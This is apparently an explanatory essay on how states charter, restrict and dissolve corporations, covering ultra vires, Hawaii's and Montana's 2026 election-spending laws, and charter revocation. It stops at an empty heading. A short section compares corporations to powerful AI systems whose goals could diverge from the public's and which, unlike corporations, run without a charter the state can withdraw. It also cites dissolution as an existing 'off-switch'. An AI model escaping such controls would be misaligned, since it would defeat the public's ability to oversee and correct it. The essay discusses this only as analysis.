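# State Power to Charter, Regulate and Dissolve Corporations as a Check on Organizational Misalignment

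## Why a corporation depends on the state

A corporation is an organization that the law treats as a person, separate from the people who own it, manage it or work for it. A state creates it by granting a charter, which today is usually a short certificate that the founders file with a public office. The state keeps powers over the corporation after creating it. Legislatures can restrict what corporations may do, prosecutors can charge them with crimes, and courts can sometimes dissolve them. In the United States, most of this power lies with the individual states. The Constitutional Convention of 1787 considered giving Congress an express power to grant charters but did not. *From Special Privilege to General Utility* (Hamill, 1999) shows that the states had taken over chartering by the 1810s. Whether these powers can really check a harmful organization depends first on how much the organization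 needs what the state gives it.

### What incorporation confers

If ten people run a mill together without incorporating, they own the machinery jointly and each of them owes all of the mill's debts. If one partner goes bankrupt, that partner's personal creditors can generally force a sale of the business. If the ten incorporate, a new legal person owns the mill, signs its contracts and appears in court under its own name, which lawyers call separate legal personality. The corporation also has perpetual duration, so it continues when shareholders die or sell their shares. Its owners have limited liability, which means they can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. According to Hamill, founders of early American corporations mostly wanted the long life, the pooled capital and the ability to hold property. Limited liability came later, and unevenly from state to state.

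A corporation depends on the state to own property, make contracts and sue, since a judge has to accept its name on a deed or a complaint. It also depends on the state, less visibly, to keep the mill's property separate from its owners' private affairs. In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) regard this separation as the essential contribution of organizational law. A corporation's creditors have first claim on its assets, while a bankrupt shareholder's creditors can take over the shares but cannot break up the mill. By their analysis, partners who wanted the same result by contract would each need a waiver from every personal creditor, present and future. Each partner would also have a reason to cheat, since a bank that can seize part of a mill will lend on better terms. This account became the dominant one among business law scholars, according to *Organizational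 Law as Commitment Device* (2017).

A corporation also needs a special legal rule to keep its capital over a long life. Co-owners of property can promise not to demand their shares for some years, but the law may not let them promise this forever. Without the special rule, any owner could eventually withdraw capital.

Limited liability depends only partly on the state, because a firm can obtain it from its lenders by agreement. England withheld it from manufacturing companies until 1855, yet by 1844 the country had nearly a thousand unincorporated joint stock companies, some with thousands of shareholders. These companies commonly put "Limited" after their names and wrote a clause to that effect into their contracts, and judges came to enforce the clause against creditors who had agreed to it. But a stranger injured by a company, such as the victim of a boiler explosion, has made no such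 agreement, so only the law can limit what shareholders owe the victim to the amount they invested. Hansmann and Kraakman see little justification for this rule, which they describe as an accident of history. The rule is hard to reconcile with the view that incorporation is a purely private affair, because owners could never have bargained for this protection, and it lets them leave part of the cost of their business with outsiders.

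### Charters granted one at a time

For centuries a corporation needed its own individual grant, first from the crown and later from a legislature. James I, for example, chartered the Virginia Company of London in 1606 to settle the American coast. Under a new charter in 1609, the company sold shares and could make its own laws. The Library of Congress' *Evolution of the Virginia Colony, 1611-1624* explains that these laws only had to be compatible with English law. *The Virginia Company Of London, 1606-1624* describes the venture as both public and private, and investors expected it to advance England's fortunes along with their own.

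In 1622 an attack by the Powhatan leader Opechancanough devastated the Virginia Company's colony. Royal investigators then found that disease and mismanagement had killed more settlers than the raids had, according to Macmillan's *From Private Company to Royal Government*. The reference publisher EBSCO puts the money lost at more than £200,000. James first wanted the company to hand over its charters for revision. His August 1624 commission to the colony's governor, reproduced by NPS History, records that the company "did not submit their charters to be reformed". The crown's lawyers then brought a *quo warranto*, a legal action requiring a corporation to show by what right it exercises its powers, and the court voided the charters. The investors lost control, but the settlement and its tobacco trade continued, and Virginia remained a royal colony until 1776.

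Later in the century, James II put the same power to worse use, revoking the charters of English boroughs to control parliamentary elections. *Corporations and American Democracy* (Lamoreaux and Novak, 2017) lists this among the causes of the revolution of 1688.

After independence, American state legislatures took over granting charters. *The Evolution Of Corporations In England And America* describes how founders had to get a private bill through committee, both houses and the governor's office. The charter usually gave them narrow permission to run a bank or to build a particular bridge or canal, often with a monopoly on tolls or a power to take land. Legislators assumed that a later statute could revoke a charter. Pennsylvania repealed the charter of the Bank of North America in 1785. Hamill notes that the bank's directors then obtained a replacement from Delaware. Pennsylvania later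 gave the bank a new charter on stricter terms.

### Dartmouth College and the reserved power

In 1819 the U.S. Supreme Court stopped states from repealing corporate charters at will. The case concerned Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, which George III had chartered in 1769 under a board of twelve trustees who chose their own successors. In 1815 the board removed the college's president, John Wheelock, the founder's son. The legislature responded by amending the charter and authorizing a new board, which reappointed him. *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About?* (O'Kelley, 2021) recounts that the college then split in two, each half with its own faculty and students and each claiming to be the lawful corporation. The old trustees sued. In *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, the Court held that the charter was a contract and that New Hampshire had violated the constitutional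 clause that forbids states to impair contracts.

The reasoning protected businesses as well as colleges. Justice Joseph Story, who wrote a separate opinion, classed a bank or turnpike company with private shareholders as a private corporation, even if its work served the public. The Court has never overruled the doctrine (Levy, *Dartmouth College v. Woodward 4 Wheaton 518 (1819)*). But Story left the states two ways around it. A corporation could still lose its privileges "by due process of law", which meant by the judgment of a court. A legislature could also keep the power to change a charter, but "it must be reserved in the grant" (quoted in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong).

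States quickly began reserving the power to change the charters they granted. Lawyers call such a clause a reserved power, and New Hampshire, which lost the Dartmouth College case, now has one of the plainest. Its current statute, *Reserved Power; Limitation*, lets lawmakers change or repeal any corporation's charter whenever they choose, though a repeal doesn't affect claims that people already have against the corporation, its members or its officers. States have also used these clauses to change how companies are governed internally. In *Looker v. Maynard* (1900), the Supreme Court relied on one in Michigan's constitution to let the state change how shareholders elect directors, so that a minority could concentrate its votes and win a seat on the board.

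A corporation had to obey ordinary law even if its charter reserved no power to the state. Lamoreaux and Novak cite a Vermont railroad that argued in 1855 that its 1843 charter excused it from a later statute on fencing the track. The state's chief justice rejected the argument. *Dartmouth College* barred states from rewriting a charter unless they had reserved the right to do so, and states regained that power by writing the reservation into charters.

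### Incorporation by filing a form

General incorporation laws eventually replaced individual charters, allowing anyone who meets a statute's conditions to form a corporation by filing a certificate. Granting charters individually was slow and encouraged corruption. In the 1830s, the New York legislature received about seventy petitions for bank charters a year and granted roughly a tenth of them, and the political machine that controlled it used charters to reward its supporters.

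New York had already tried the alternative for manufacturers in an 1811 act. *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access* (Hilt, 2017) identifies the act as the first of its kind. It covered only listed industries, capped a company's capital at $100,000 and limited its existence to twenty years. Trade restrictions had cut off imports, and the state probably wanted factories. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How the Business of Privateering Contributed to the Evolution of Corporate Law* likewise treats early general laws as deliberate industrial policy. Ohio, New Jersey and Illinois copied the act and then repealed their copies. The idea spread in the 1840s, and by 1860 twenty-seven of the thirty-two states and organized territories had such a law.

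Legislators were still cautious about corporations when they wrote these laws. Pennsylvania limited corporations to twenty years, Ohio to forty, and New York and New Jersey to fifty, while Massachusetts set no limit. A company with a fixed term would cease to exist when the term ended unless the state agreed to extend it, and nobody had to prove wrongdoing first. Today a corporation can normally last indefinitely and pursue any lawful business.

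Special charters remained common long after states began passing general incorporation laws. By 1860 the states had created more than 22,000 corporations by special act and only about 4,000 under general laws, according to the Systemic Justice Project's *From the Public Charter to Private Power*. Hamill counted almost 20,000 further special charters from 1875 onward and dates their real decline to about 1904. By then states were also loosening the conditions in their general laws, partly because they had begun to compete for incorporation fees.

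General incorporation changed the state's position more than its formal powers. A legislature that grants charters one by one can refuse a bad one, but an office that files certificates will usually learn that a corporation is harmful only after the harm has occurred. Close supervision is unlikely in any case because there are so many corporations. The United States had about 300,000 business corporations in the 1910s and about 4.5 million a century later, or one for every seventy people.

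### Three theories of the corporation

When a state dissolves a corporation, it may be taking back something of its own or destroying something that belongs to others, depending on what a corporation is. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) sorts theories of what a corporation is into three groups.

According to the concession theory, a corporation exists only because the state created it. The theory's defenders usually quote Chief Justice John Marshall, who in the Dartmouth College case called the corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". If they are right, a state needs little more than a breach of the charter to justify dissolving a corporation, and perhaps not even that if it has reserved the power to repeal the charter.

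The contractual theory treats a corporation as a set of private agreements among its members, which the state's certificate saves them from writing out. On this view, a state that dissolves a corporation interferes with its members' property and freedom of association, and must justify doing so to them. Hansmann and Kraakman identified the theory's weak point, which is that members cannot bind their personal creditors or the victims of their accidents by agreeing among themselves. A contractualist can reply that this only entitles the state to withdraw limited liability and the protection of the company's assets, leaving the members free to carry on as partners at their own risk.

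Real-entity theorists hold that an organization has its own interests and identity, which the law recognizes rather than creates. Some call corporations moral persons. On this view, dissolving a corporation would be close to punishing it, and would call for proof of fault and a penalty proportionate to the offense. The view also makes it easier to blame the corporation itself, as well as its managers, for what it does. Chesterman finds the theory more popular with theorists and sociologists than with legislators and judges, and notes that in practice the state still decides whether to grant legal recognition.

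Marshall's sentence supports the concession theory less than its fame suggests. He almost immediately listed "immortality" and "individuality" among a corporation's properties, and O'Kelley argues that Marshall presumed corporations to have the same constitutional rights as people unless there was clear evidence otherwise. Lamoreaux and Novak read the same passage as a principle of limited rights that governed American law deep into the twentieth century. This disagreement matters less to whether a state can end a corporation, since Story, who sided with Marshall in the case, assumed that a corporation could forfeit its privileges in court. The theories differ mainly over how good a reason the state needs and who must hear the case, and none gives a corporation a right to exist regardless of what it does.

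### Organizational misalignment

Organizational misalignment occurs when an organization persistently pursues goals that conflict with those of the public or of the people it exists to serve. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses a tobacco company as an example. The company earns more by selling more cigarettes, which kill many of the people who buy them. Nobody in the company needs to want customers to die. Chemists, salespeople and accountants do their jobs, and together they cause a harm that most of them would not choose.

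Writers on AI risk care about corporations' dependence on the state because corporations are a common analogy for powerful AI. Both can pursue a goal with more resources than any individual has. Some people find the comparison reassuring, since societies have lived with corporations for centuries, but Arbital notes that corporations consist of humans, who think at human speed and might balk at a monstrous plan, and that their managers personally face legal penalties. Corporations also depend on a charter, a difference Arbital does not discuss. A corporation needs a state's recognition to own property or sue, and the state can withdraw it, whereas software runs on any suitable computer without a charter. The analogy may fail here, in which case the long experience of governing corporations would be poor evidence that people can govern AI. This changes if an AI system acts through a corporation,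 and *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) even calls the state's power to dissolve corporations an off-switch that already exists.

A state's powers over a corporation fall under five heads.

| Power | What the state does | Who bears the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Restricts by statute or charter what the corporation may do | The corporation, which continues to exist |
| Revoke | Asks a court to end the corporation for abusing or exceeding its charter | The corporation, and owners who receive only what creditors leave |
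| Prosecute or license | Brings criminal charges, negotiates conditions, or withdraws a license that the business needs | The corporation and its line of business |
| Reach owners | Sets limited liability aside through a court | Shareholders, including parent companies |
| Reach managers | Imposes damages, bans or prison on individuals | Directors and officers |

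## Limits on what a corporation may do

A state can restrict what a corporation may do without dissolving it. Courts once enforced such restrictions through the ultra vires ("beyond the powers") doctrine, under which a corporation had no legal capacity to do anything its charter did not authorize. If the directors of a canal company signed a contract to build a theater, the contract was void.

The doctrine had almost vanished from business law by the end of the twentieth century. In 2026 Hawaii and Montana revived it solely to stop corporations from spending money on elections.

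### How the doctrine worked

Founders stated in the charter what business the corporation would carry on. Courts read this purpose clause as a grant of power and added whatever was reasonably incidental to it, so a railway company could buy coal and hire clerks without express permission. Any act beyond these powers was void, so either party to a contract, including the company itself, could escape it by pleading that the company had lacked the power to make it. A shareholder could ask a court to stop the directors before they acted. The state could bring a *quo warranto*, as the crown did against the Virginia Company.

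The leading English case is *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v Riche* (1875). The company's founders had registered it to make and sell railway carriages and to work as "mechanical engineers and general contractors". Its directors bought a concession to build a railway in Belgium and hired a contractor, Riche, to build it. The company later backed out, and Riche sued. The House of Lords read "general contractors" to cover only the sort of engineering work that the rest of the clause described, and held the contract void. Riche's lawyers argued that the shareholders had approved the deal. Lord Cairns answered that even unanimous approval would not have helped, because shareholders cannot authorize what the company has no power to do.

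The U.S. Supreme Court was as strict in *Central Transportation v. Pullman* (1891). Central Transportation, a Pennsylvania corporation, ran sleeping cars on the railroads. In 1870 it leased its cars, patents and contracts to its rival Pullman for 99 years, at $264,000 a year, and promised to stay out of the business. Pullman stopped paying in the 1880s, and Central sued for the rent. Justice Horace Gray held that a company chartered to serve the traveling public could not hand over its whole business and stop operating. The lease was therefore void, even though both sides had performed it for years. Central could not collect the rent, but in 1898 the Court let it recover the value of property that Pullman had received.

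Gray justified the rule partly by the public's interest in keeping corporations within the powers granted to them. He added that shareholders had not agreed to risk their money on ventures outside the charter, and that anyone who dealt with a corporation had a duty to know its limits. But no public official brought either case. Ashbury and Pullman each invoked the doctrine to get out of a contract, and any protection for the public was incidental.

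### Why it declined

The ultra vires doctrine was hardest on people who had done nothing wrong. A company's purpose clause was in a public register, so English judges presumed that everyone who traded with the company had read it. In *Re Jon Beauforte* (1953), a company registered to make women's clothes had switched to making veneered panels and then failed. A merchant had supplied coke to heat the factory, but the court refused to let the merchant claim the unpaid bill from the company's remaining assets because the company had no power to run the business that used the coke.

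Drafters learned to write purpose clauses broad enough to cover any business. New York chartered the Manhattan Company in 1799 to supply the city with water. Aaron Burr, its main promoter, had inserted a clause letting the company use its surplus capital in other financial dealings, and it soon opened a bank. General incorporation made such drafting easier because it let founders write their own purpose clauses. In *Cotman v Brougham* (1918), the House of Lords considered a rubber company whose memorandum listed some thirty kinds of business and declared each independent of the rest. The judges disliked the practice but enforced the clause. Since 1967, Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are chartered, has accepted a single sentence permitting "any lawful act or activity".

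Founders could make the limits on their own corporation's purposes as broad as they liked, so those limits were no longer much of a public restraint. They served mostly as a technical excuse for not paying, and legislatures abolished that excuse. American states began to do so in the first half of the twentieth century. Britain abolished it in stages, and under its Companies Act 2006 a new company's objects, or stated purposes, are unrestricted unless its founders choose otherwise.

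### What survives in Delaware

Section 124 of Delaware's corporation statute, which is typical of the modern rule, provides that no corporate act or transfer of property is invalid merely because the corporation lacked the power to do it. If a company whose charter confines it to running hotels agrees to buy a mine, neither the company nor the seller can back out on the ground that mining is outside the company's powers.

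Section 124 still allows the lack of power to be raised in three situations. First, a stockholder can sue to stop the purchase. If the contract already exists, the court may cancel it only if everyone who signed it is before the court and cancellation would be fair. The court may compensate the seller for losses, but not for expected profit. Second, the corporation can sue the directors or officers who exceeded its powers for whatever the mine cost it. A receiver or stockholders can also bring this suit on the corporation's behalf. Third, the attorney general can sue to stop the unauthorized business or to dissolve the corporation.

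These remedies sensibly repair the old doctrine by putting the burden on insiders and the state rather than on the outsider who sold the mine. The repair matters little in practice, because a company whose charter allows any lawful activity can hardly exceed it. The exceptions are companies that deliberately keep a narrow purpose clause, such as a subsidiary restricted to holding one building to protect its lenders.

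### Whether illegal acts are beyond a corporation's powers

Kent Greenfield, a law professor at Boston College, argued in *Ultra Vires Lives!* (2001) that every corporate charter still contains one limit. States let people incorporate for *lawful* purposes, so even the broadest purpose clause cannot include a power to break the law, and a corporation that knowingly breaks it acts ultra vires. On this view, directors may not choose to break the law because the profit would exceed the fine. A stockholder could sue to stop the crime, and its profitability would be no defense for the managers.

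The argument has some judicial support. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, the owner of a West Virginia coal mine where an explosion had killed 29 workers, a Delaware judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." But the judge was discussing what directors owe the corporation, and the principle may concern those duties rather than the corporation's powers. In the statute, "lawful" describes the business. A parcel company whose vans park illegally is pursuing a lawful business by unlawful means, and a court would need a further argument to conclude that the company had no power to send out the vans. If it had no such power, the attorney general could in theory seek its dissolution under section 124 for parking violations. To avoid that result, courts would have to add a test of seriousness that the statute does not contain.

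Greenfield's reading also gives the main remedy to stockholders and the attorney general, who have little reason to use it. Stockholders share in the profits of an undetected offense and rarely hear of one in time to prevent it. The attorney general can usually prosecute the offense directly, without any theory of corporate power. The argument is most useful against the defense that managers who break the law for profit are only doing their job. It adds little protection for outsiders beyond the law that the corporation has already broken, and it does not cover harm that is legal.

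### Hawaii and Montana withhold the power to spend on elections

Hawaii's governor signed Act 11 on May 14, 2026, and Montana's voters approved Initiative 194 on November 3. Both measures respond to *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), in which the Supreme Court held that government may not ban corporations from spending their own money independently on elections. Montana had banned such spending in 1912, after copper magnates had dominated its politics for years, and the Court struck down that law in 2012 without a full hearing.

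Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, supplied much of the legal theory. He proposed that states stop granting corporations the power, whereas an ordinary ban forbids them to use a power they have. An early Montana draft would have amended the state constitution to revoke every corporate power and then restore all but this one. The version that voters approved is an ordinary statute.

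The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026) revives the old doctrine for election spending. The act keeps the state's existing rule, which is much like Delaware's section 124, for almost everything a corporation does. But it excludes spending on candidates and ballot questions from that rule and declares such spending "ultra vires and void". For example, a Hawaiian hotel company that buys a mine outside its purpose clause will still own the mine, but if it pays for a campaign advertisement on or after July 1, 2027, the payment will have no legal validity.

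The text in the Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)* applies to every "artificial person", meaning any entity that owes its existence, legal status or limited liability to Montana law. The official summary lists corporations, nonprofits, trusts, partnerships, trade associations and unincorporated associations. Registered political committees may still spend. News and commentary are exempt unless a party, candidate or political committee owns or controls the publisher.

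Political spending by an artificial person is "void from the beginning". It creates no enforceable rights, and nobody can ratify it afterward, which is the rule that defeated Riche in 1875. This also seems to bring back the old unfairness, because a radio station that runs a political advertisement for a company may have no claim if the company does not pay, although the text does not deal with that case directly.

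The heavier penalty for an artificial person that spends on an election is forfeiture of all its "charter privileges", which include limited liability, perpetual duration and the right to continue under its own name. The penalty is the same whatever the amount spent. Under a literal reading, a family hardware store that bought a small newspaper advertisement against a school levy would expose its owners to the store's debts, and a large company would expose thousands of shareholders who had no part in the decision. The text does not specify whether owners would be liable for debts from before the forfeiture. It describes forfeiture as automatic but also requires the secretary of state to write rules for notice and a hearing, so an official will probably have to act before a corporation loses its privileges.

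A company can apply to have its privileges restored. It must first give up everything it spent, whether or not its side won the vote, and certify that it will comply in future. The legislature or a state agency may add conditions. The text requires "full disgorgement" but does not say who receives the money.

I-194 also covers companies chartered elsewhere if they do business or hold property in Montana. It treats a company that pays for or directs political spending in Montana as doing business there, even if the company has no other connection to the state. But forfeiture applies only to privileges that Montana law confers. A Delaware corporation's shareholders would keep their limited liability, because Delaware law governs it under the internal affairs doctrine. The summary that voters saw described the penalty as losing all privileges to do business in Montana, which would hurt an out-of-state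 company, but the law's list of privileges does not mention permission to do business. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could add it. If it did not, the law would threaten companies chartered in Montana more than those chartered elsewhere.

Hawaii gives its officials more discretion, letting the attorney general or the director of commerce choose among six penalties that range from extra reporting and a bar on state contracts to revocation of the charter and dissolution. The entire act falls if a final judgment invalidates any part of its rule on out-of-state companies, presumably because legislators did not want to stop local businesses from spending on elections while mainland ones continued. A much stranger clause provides that if a court's ruling would restore a class of companies' power to spend on elections, that class also loses the grant of powers that the act would otherwise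 leave it. Read literally, the clause could leave a company that won its case without statutory powers, unless the whole act had already fallen. A court would probably avoid that reading.

### The constitutional dispute

Opponents say the states have banned speech under another name. *Hawaii's end run around ‘Citizens United’ faces a First Amendment roadblock* (Reason, 2026) objects that Hawaii has simply relabeled political speech as a "power" that it can revoke. Opponents can also rely on the rule against unconstitutional conditions, under which government may not make people give up a constitutional right to receive a benefit. They can argue that the states break this rule by granting incorporation on condition that the corporation stay silent at election time.

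Moore replies that every corporation in the Court's campaign finance cases already had the power to spend and was defending its right to use it. A corporation without that power has no such right to defend. Moore also argues that the rule against unconstitutional conditions does not apply, because it protects what people do outside a government program. The owners of a Montana company can still spend their own money as they like, so they have given up only the use of one legal form. Moore also cites nineteenth-century decisions, including *Greenwood v. Freight Co.* (1882), in which the Court held that a legislature needs no reason to take back a power it reserved the right to withdraw.

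Those older decisions addressed the problem left by *Dartmouth College*, and establish only that Montana may withdraw a corporate power without violating the contract clause. Moore also needs to show that the state may do so in order to prevent speech. For out-of-state companies, Moore relies on *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), but in *Terral v. Burke Construction* (1922) the Court held that Arkansas could not cancel a Missouri company's license for taking a dispute to federal court. It reasoned that a state may not make a company give up a constitutional right as a condition of entry, even if the state could exclude the company altogether.

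One passage in *Citizens United* is hard to answer. Defenders of the federal ban had argued that corporations receive limited liability and perpetual life from the state and can fairly be asked for something in return. The majority replied that a state cannot demand the surrender of First Amendment rights "as the price of those special advantages". It also held that letting a corporation set up a political committee does not cure a ban, because the committee is a separate association. Justice William Rehnquist had made an argument close to Moore's in a 1978 dissent, when the Court struck down a Massachusetts law against corporate spending on referendums.

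Hawaii's legislators argue that limited liability is a benefit like the tax treatment of charities. Charities that receive tax-deductible gifts may not campaign for candidates, and federal courts have upheld that restriction because the tax treatment is a subsidy. But a charity can give up its tax status and then campaign as the same corporation, whereas a Hawaiian company that wants to campaign would have to stop being a company. Moore would answer that the owners never needed the company in order to speak. That answer is weaker for people of modest means, who often pool their money in a nonprofit because none of them could pay for an advertisement alone. It is weakest for an unincorporated association, which its members can create by agreement without a charter, though Hawaii's act describes even that association's existence as a conditional grant from the state.

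The theory also has no obvious limit. If a state may decline to grant the power to spend on elections, it might also be allowed to decline to grant the power to publish a newspaper or to sue the government. Both laws exempt news organizations, but under Moore's theory the state could remove those exemptions. A defender could answer that the First Amendment would still forbid a state to treat companies differently because of their opinions. A defender who says this concedes that the amendment limits how states define corporate powers. The dispute is then over where the limit falls, and *Citizens United* is the nearest precedent.

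Moore is right that the Supreme Court has never decided the exact question, but the challengers have the better case under its existing decisions. A trial judge cannot overrule *Citizens United*, even if its critics are correct about its effects. One critic, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), supports Hawaii in court. CREW's *The problems Citizens United created support Hawaii’s innovative solution* argues that the safeguards the Court expected to restrain corporate election spending have failed. That argument gives the Supreme Court a reason to reconsider its decision, but perhaps supports little else.

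### The lawsuits so far

Hawaii faces two federal suits. The Grassroot Institute of Hawaii, a think tank, filed the first on June 5, 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce announced the second on September 24 in *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026). Opposition extends beyond business. In *The ACLU Didn't Need To Join This Fight*, Silvert (2026) announced leaving the national American Civil Liberties Union because it had joined the groups suing the state.

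*Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), a chronology published by supporters of the law, records that Judge Leslie Kobayashi now has both cases. She heard argument in the first on October 13 and decided to rule on the Chamber's request for a temporary block from the written briefs alone. As of November 13, she had not ruled on either request.

A group of nonprofits and the state Republican Party sued to block Montana's initiative at 11:15 on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result, according to The Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). The initiative won by 65% to 34% with nearly all votes counted. The plaintiffs cite *Citizens United* eleven times in their complaint and also argue that the initiative's wording is vague. The party is not itself a corporation, but it says the law injures it because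 corporations often spend money to its benefit, according to *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative* (Winger, 2026). The initiative takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court intervenes. Moore expects the litigation to take months or years and thinks it could reach the Supreme Court.

Another difficulty in both states is that the attorney general must defend and enforce the law. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, declined in mid-November to defend the initiative on the ground that it infringes free speech (O'Neil, 2026, *Knudsen won’t defend I-194’s constitutionality*). The group behind the measure then asked the court to let it defend the measure instead (O’Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*). Even if the group wins, I-194 leaves enforcement suits to the attorney general, and Knudsen thinks the law is unconstitutional.

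Hawaii's governor is replacing Attorney General Anne Lopez, whose term ends on December 7. In *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, Fukumoto (2026) urged state senators to ask the nominee, Matthew Dvonch, where he stands on Act 11.

### Withholding other powers

Outside the field of speech, states have long withheld particular powers from corporations. Until New Jersey changed its law at the end of the 1880s, American corporations generally could not own shares in other corporations without special permission, which made it hard to assemble a group of companies under one parent. New Jersey's change made possible the giant holding companies of the 1890s, and other states' refusal to grant the same power then did much less to prevent them.

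Restrictions on corporate farming are a closer parallel to the 2026 laws. North Dakota's voters barred corporations from farming in 1932 and gave those that already owned farmland ten years to sell it. A Minnesota hospital corporation challenged the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1945. A state could therefore withdraw an important economic power from existing companies, including ones chartered elsewhere, without showing that any had misbehaved. A federal appeals court struck down a similar Nebraska measure in 2006 because it found that the measure's exceptions favored the state's residents over outsiders. A law withholding a corporate power seems most likely to survive a court challenge if it treats local and outside companies alike and the Constitution does not independently protect that power.

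A legislature could also withhold from corporations the power to run a business it considers too dangerous for limited liability, or to own certain assets. It would often gain little by doing so, because if an activity is harmful whoever carries it out, the state can forbid it to everyone and punish violations without having to determine what a corporation has the capacity to do. Withholding a power is more useful when the state objects to the corporate form itself, which lets an organization gather more money, or last longer, than a person can.

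Much corporate harm also comes from powers that no state would withhold. The tobacco company in Arbital's example needs only the power to make and sell a product. A state could remove the power to sell tobacco, but that would be a ban on tobacco sales and would meet the same political resistance. Powers define which kinds of activity a company may carry on, but misalignment often lies in how it does them or what goal it serves by doing so. A chemical company, for example, needs the power to run a plant, and no purpose clause can distinguish a plant run safely from one run cheaply at the expense of safety.

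Limits on a corporation also don't stop the people who own or run it from acting in their own names. Hawaii and Montana both leave individuals free to spend on politics, so a company's founder can pay for a campaign out of dividends or salary. This weakens the limits more for a company owned by a billionaire than for one with many small shareholders, who would have to agree and contribute separately.

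## Revoking the charter of a business corporation

A state can also end a corporation's existence by asking a court to revoke its charter. Campaigners often call this the corporate death penalty. The best-known revocations since 1990 ended shell companies, a website business that had already closed and two bodies that spoke for the tobacco industry. The large companies that campaigners attacked in the same period kept their charters.

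### Who may sue, and on what grounds

Suits to revoke a charter descend from the writ of *quo warranto*, under which the Virginia Company had to justify its powers. In many states, the attorney general now files an ordinary civil complaint and has to prove the abuse. Generally, only the state that chartered a corporation can dissolve it, but another state can bar it from doing business there.

Private citizens can send evidence to the attorney general, but they generally cannot sue to revoke a charter. A Delaware court rejected a complaint against the trustees of a school, Middletown Academy, because the attorney general had not signed it.

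States differ in what they count as abuse and in how much discretion they give the attorney general. The table compares section 284 of the Delaware Code, section 556.07 of the Minnesota Statutes, *Corporate Charter, Vacation* (2023), and California's *Corporations Code section 1801*.

| | Delaware | Minnesota | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Abuse, misuse or nonuse of corporate powers, privileges or franchises | Offending against the act that created the corporation; abusing its powers in a way that forfeits the charter; failing to use them; in effect surrendering them; using a power the law did not confer | Serious offense against the statutes regulating corporations; fraudulent abuse or usurpation of corporate powers; conduct that another law makes a ground for forfeiture; five years of unpaid corporate tax |
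| Attorney general's choice | May sue | Must sue in cases of public interest that the state can probably prove, and in other cases if someone covers the state's costs | May sue, with or without a private complaint |
| Chance to correct | None in the section | None in the section | 30 days' written notice if the corporation could put the matter right |
| What the court may do | Revoke the charter and appoint receivers or trustees | Vacate the charter or annul the corporation's existence | Dissolve the corporation or order something milder |

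Delaware's grounds are the broadest. The section does not define "abuse" or "misuse", so a judge decides how bad the conduct has to be. California's phrase "the statutes regulating corporations" suggests company law rather than, for example, environmental law, which would narrow its grounds. A lawyer trying to dissolve a polluting corporation there would probably have to argue that it had fraudulently abused its corporate powers, and pollution often involves no fraud.

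Of the three laws, only Minnesota's obliges the attorney general to sue over misconduct, and only when the attorney general "has reason to believe" that the state can prove its case. An unwilling official can therefore say that the evidence is too weak. Delaware has reduced the role of private citizens. Under its 2016 text, *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings*, the attorney general was to proceed on the office's own motion or "upon the relation of a proper party", so a private person could prompt a suit in the state's name. The current section omits those words.

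### From complaint to judgment

Louisiana's suit against the New Orleans Debenture Redemption Company, at the end of the nineteenth century, followed all the usual steps. The company sold debentures (written promises to pay) for monthly installments and promised buyers a 50% profit. Buyers who stopped paying lost what they had already paid. The attorney general filed a petition against the company alone, arguing that the scheme was a form of gambling and that no Louisiana law allowed a corporation to run it. The attorney general also alleged that the shareholders had not paid cash for their stock.

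The company answered that it had incorporated properly under an 1888 act, that it had many contracts outstanding and that its customers wanted it to continue. It also argued that closing it would take its property without due process. The evidence at trial showed that it could probably pay its remaining customers only out of what others forfeited, and the judge found that after five years it owed more than it owned. The judge declared the charter void and permanently barred the company's officers and members from acting as a corporation. The governor appointed a liquidator, who posted a $10,000 bond, and the court ordered the officers to hand over the company's assets and books.

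The stockholders then objected that the right to be a corporation belonged to them and that nobody had sued them. In *New Orleans Debenture Redemption Co. v. Louisiana* (1901), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state could sue the company alone, and that a state may decide through its courts whether a corporation has met the conditions of its charter. Without this rule, a state might have to find and serve thousands of shareholders. But the rule also means that people can lose an investment in a case to which they were not parties. Someone who regards the corporation as a contract among its members will find that hard to accept.

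The state normally has to prove more than a breach of the charter. In an 1890 case against a member of the sugar trust, New York's highest court asked whether the corporation had exceeded or abused its powers, and whether this harmed or threatened the public. A Delaware judge quoted both questions in *Young v. National Ass'n for Advance. of White People* (1954) and added that courts usually look for a sustained course of fraud, immorality or lawbreaking, perhaps because they are reluctant to decide for themselves what injures the public.

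The defendant in the 1954 case was a segregationist group that had encouraged white parents to boycott a high school in Milford, Delaware, over the admission of eleven Black students. The attorney general wanted to revoke the group's charter and asked the court to halt all the group's activities until the trial. The judge accepted that the group had exceeded its charter and had tried to get parents to break the school attendance law. But the boycott no longer threatened attendance, and the judge thought that an injunction would deprive the group of its privileges as completely as "a death sentence after final hearing". The judge also hesitated to rule on "controversial words and actions". If other courts reason the same way, a corporation can often keep operating until the suit ends.

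Two older cases in H2O's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), a note in an online legal casebook, suggest how serious the misconduct must be. Illinois revoked the charter of a medical college that sold degrees to anyone with $25, and its courts upheld the revocation in 1899. In 1912 Tennessee's supreme court restored the charter of a Nashville baseball club because its offense, repeatedly playing on Sundays, was too minor. The note concludes that courts revoke charters only for severe and continual crimes, although the Illinois courts did not find that the medical college had committed a crime.

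### What happens to the assets and debts

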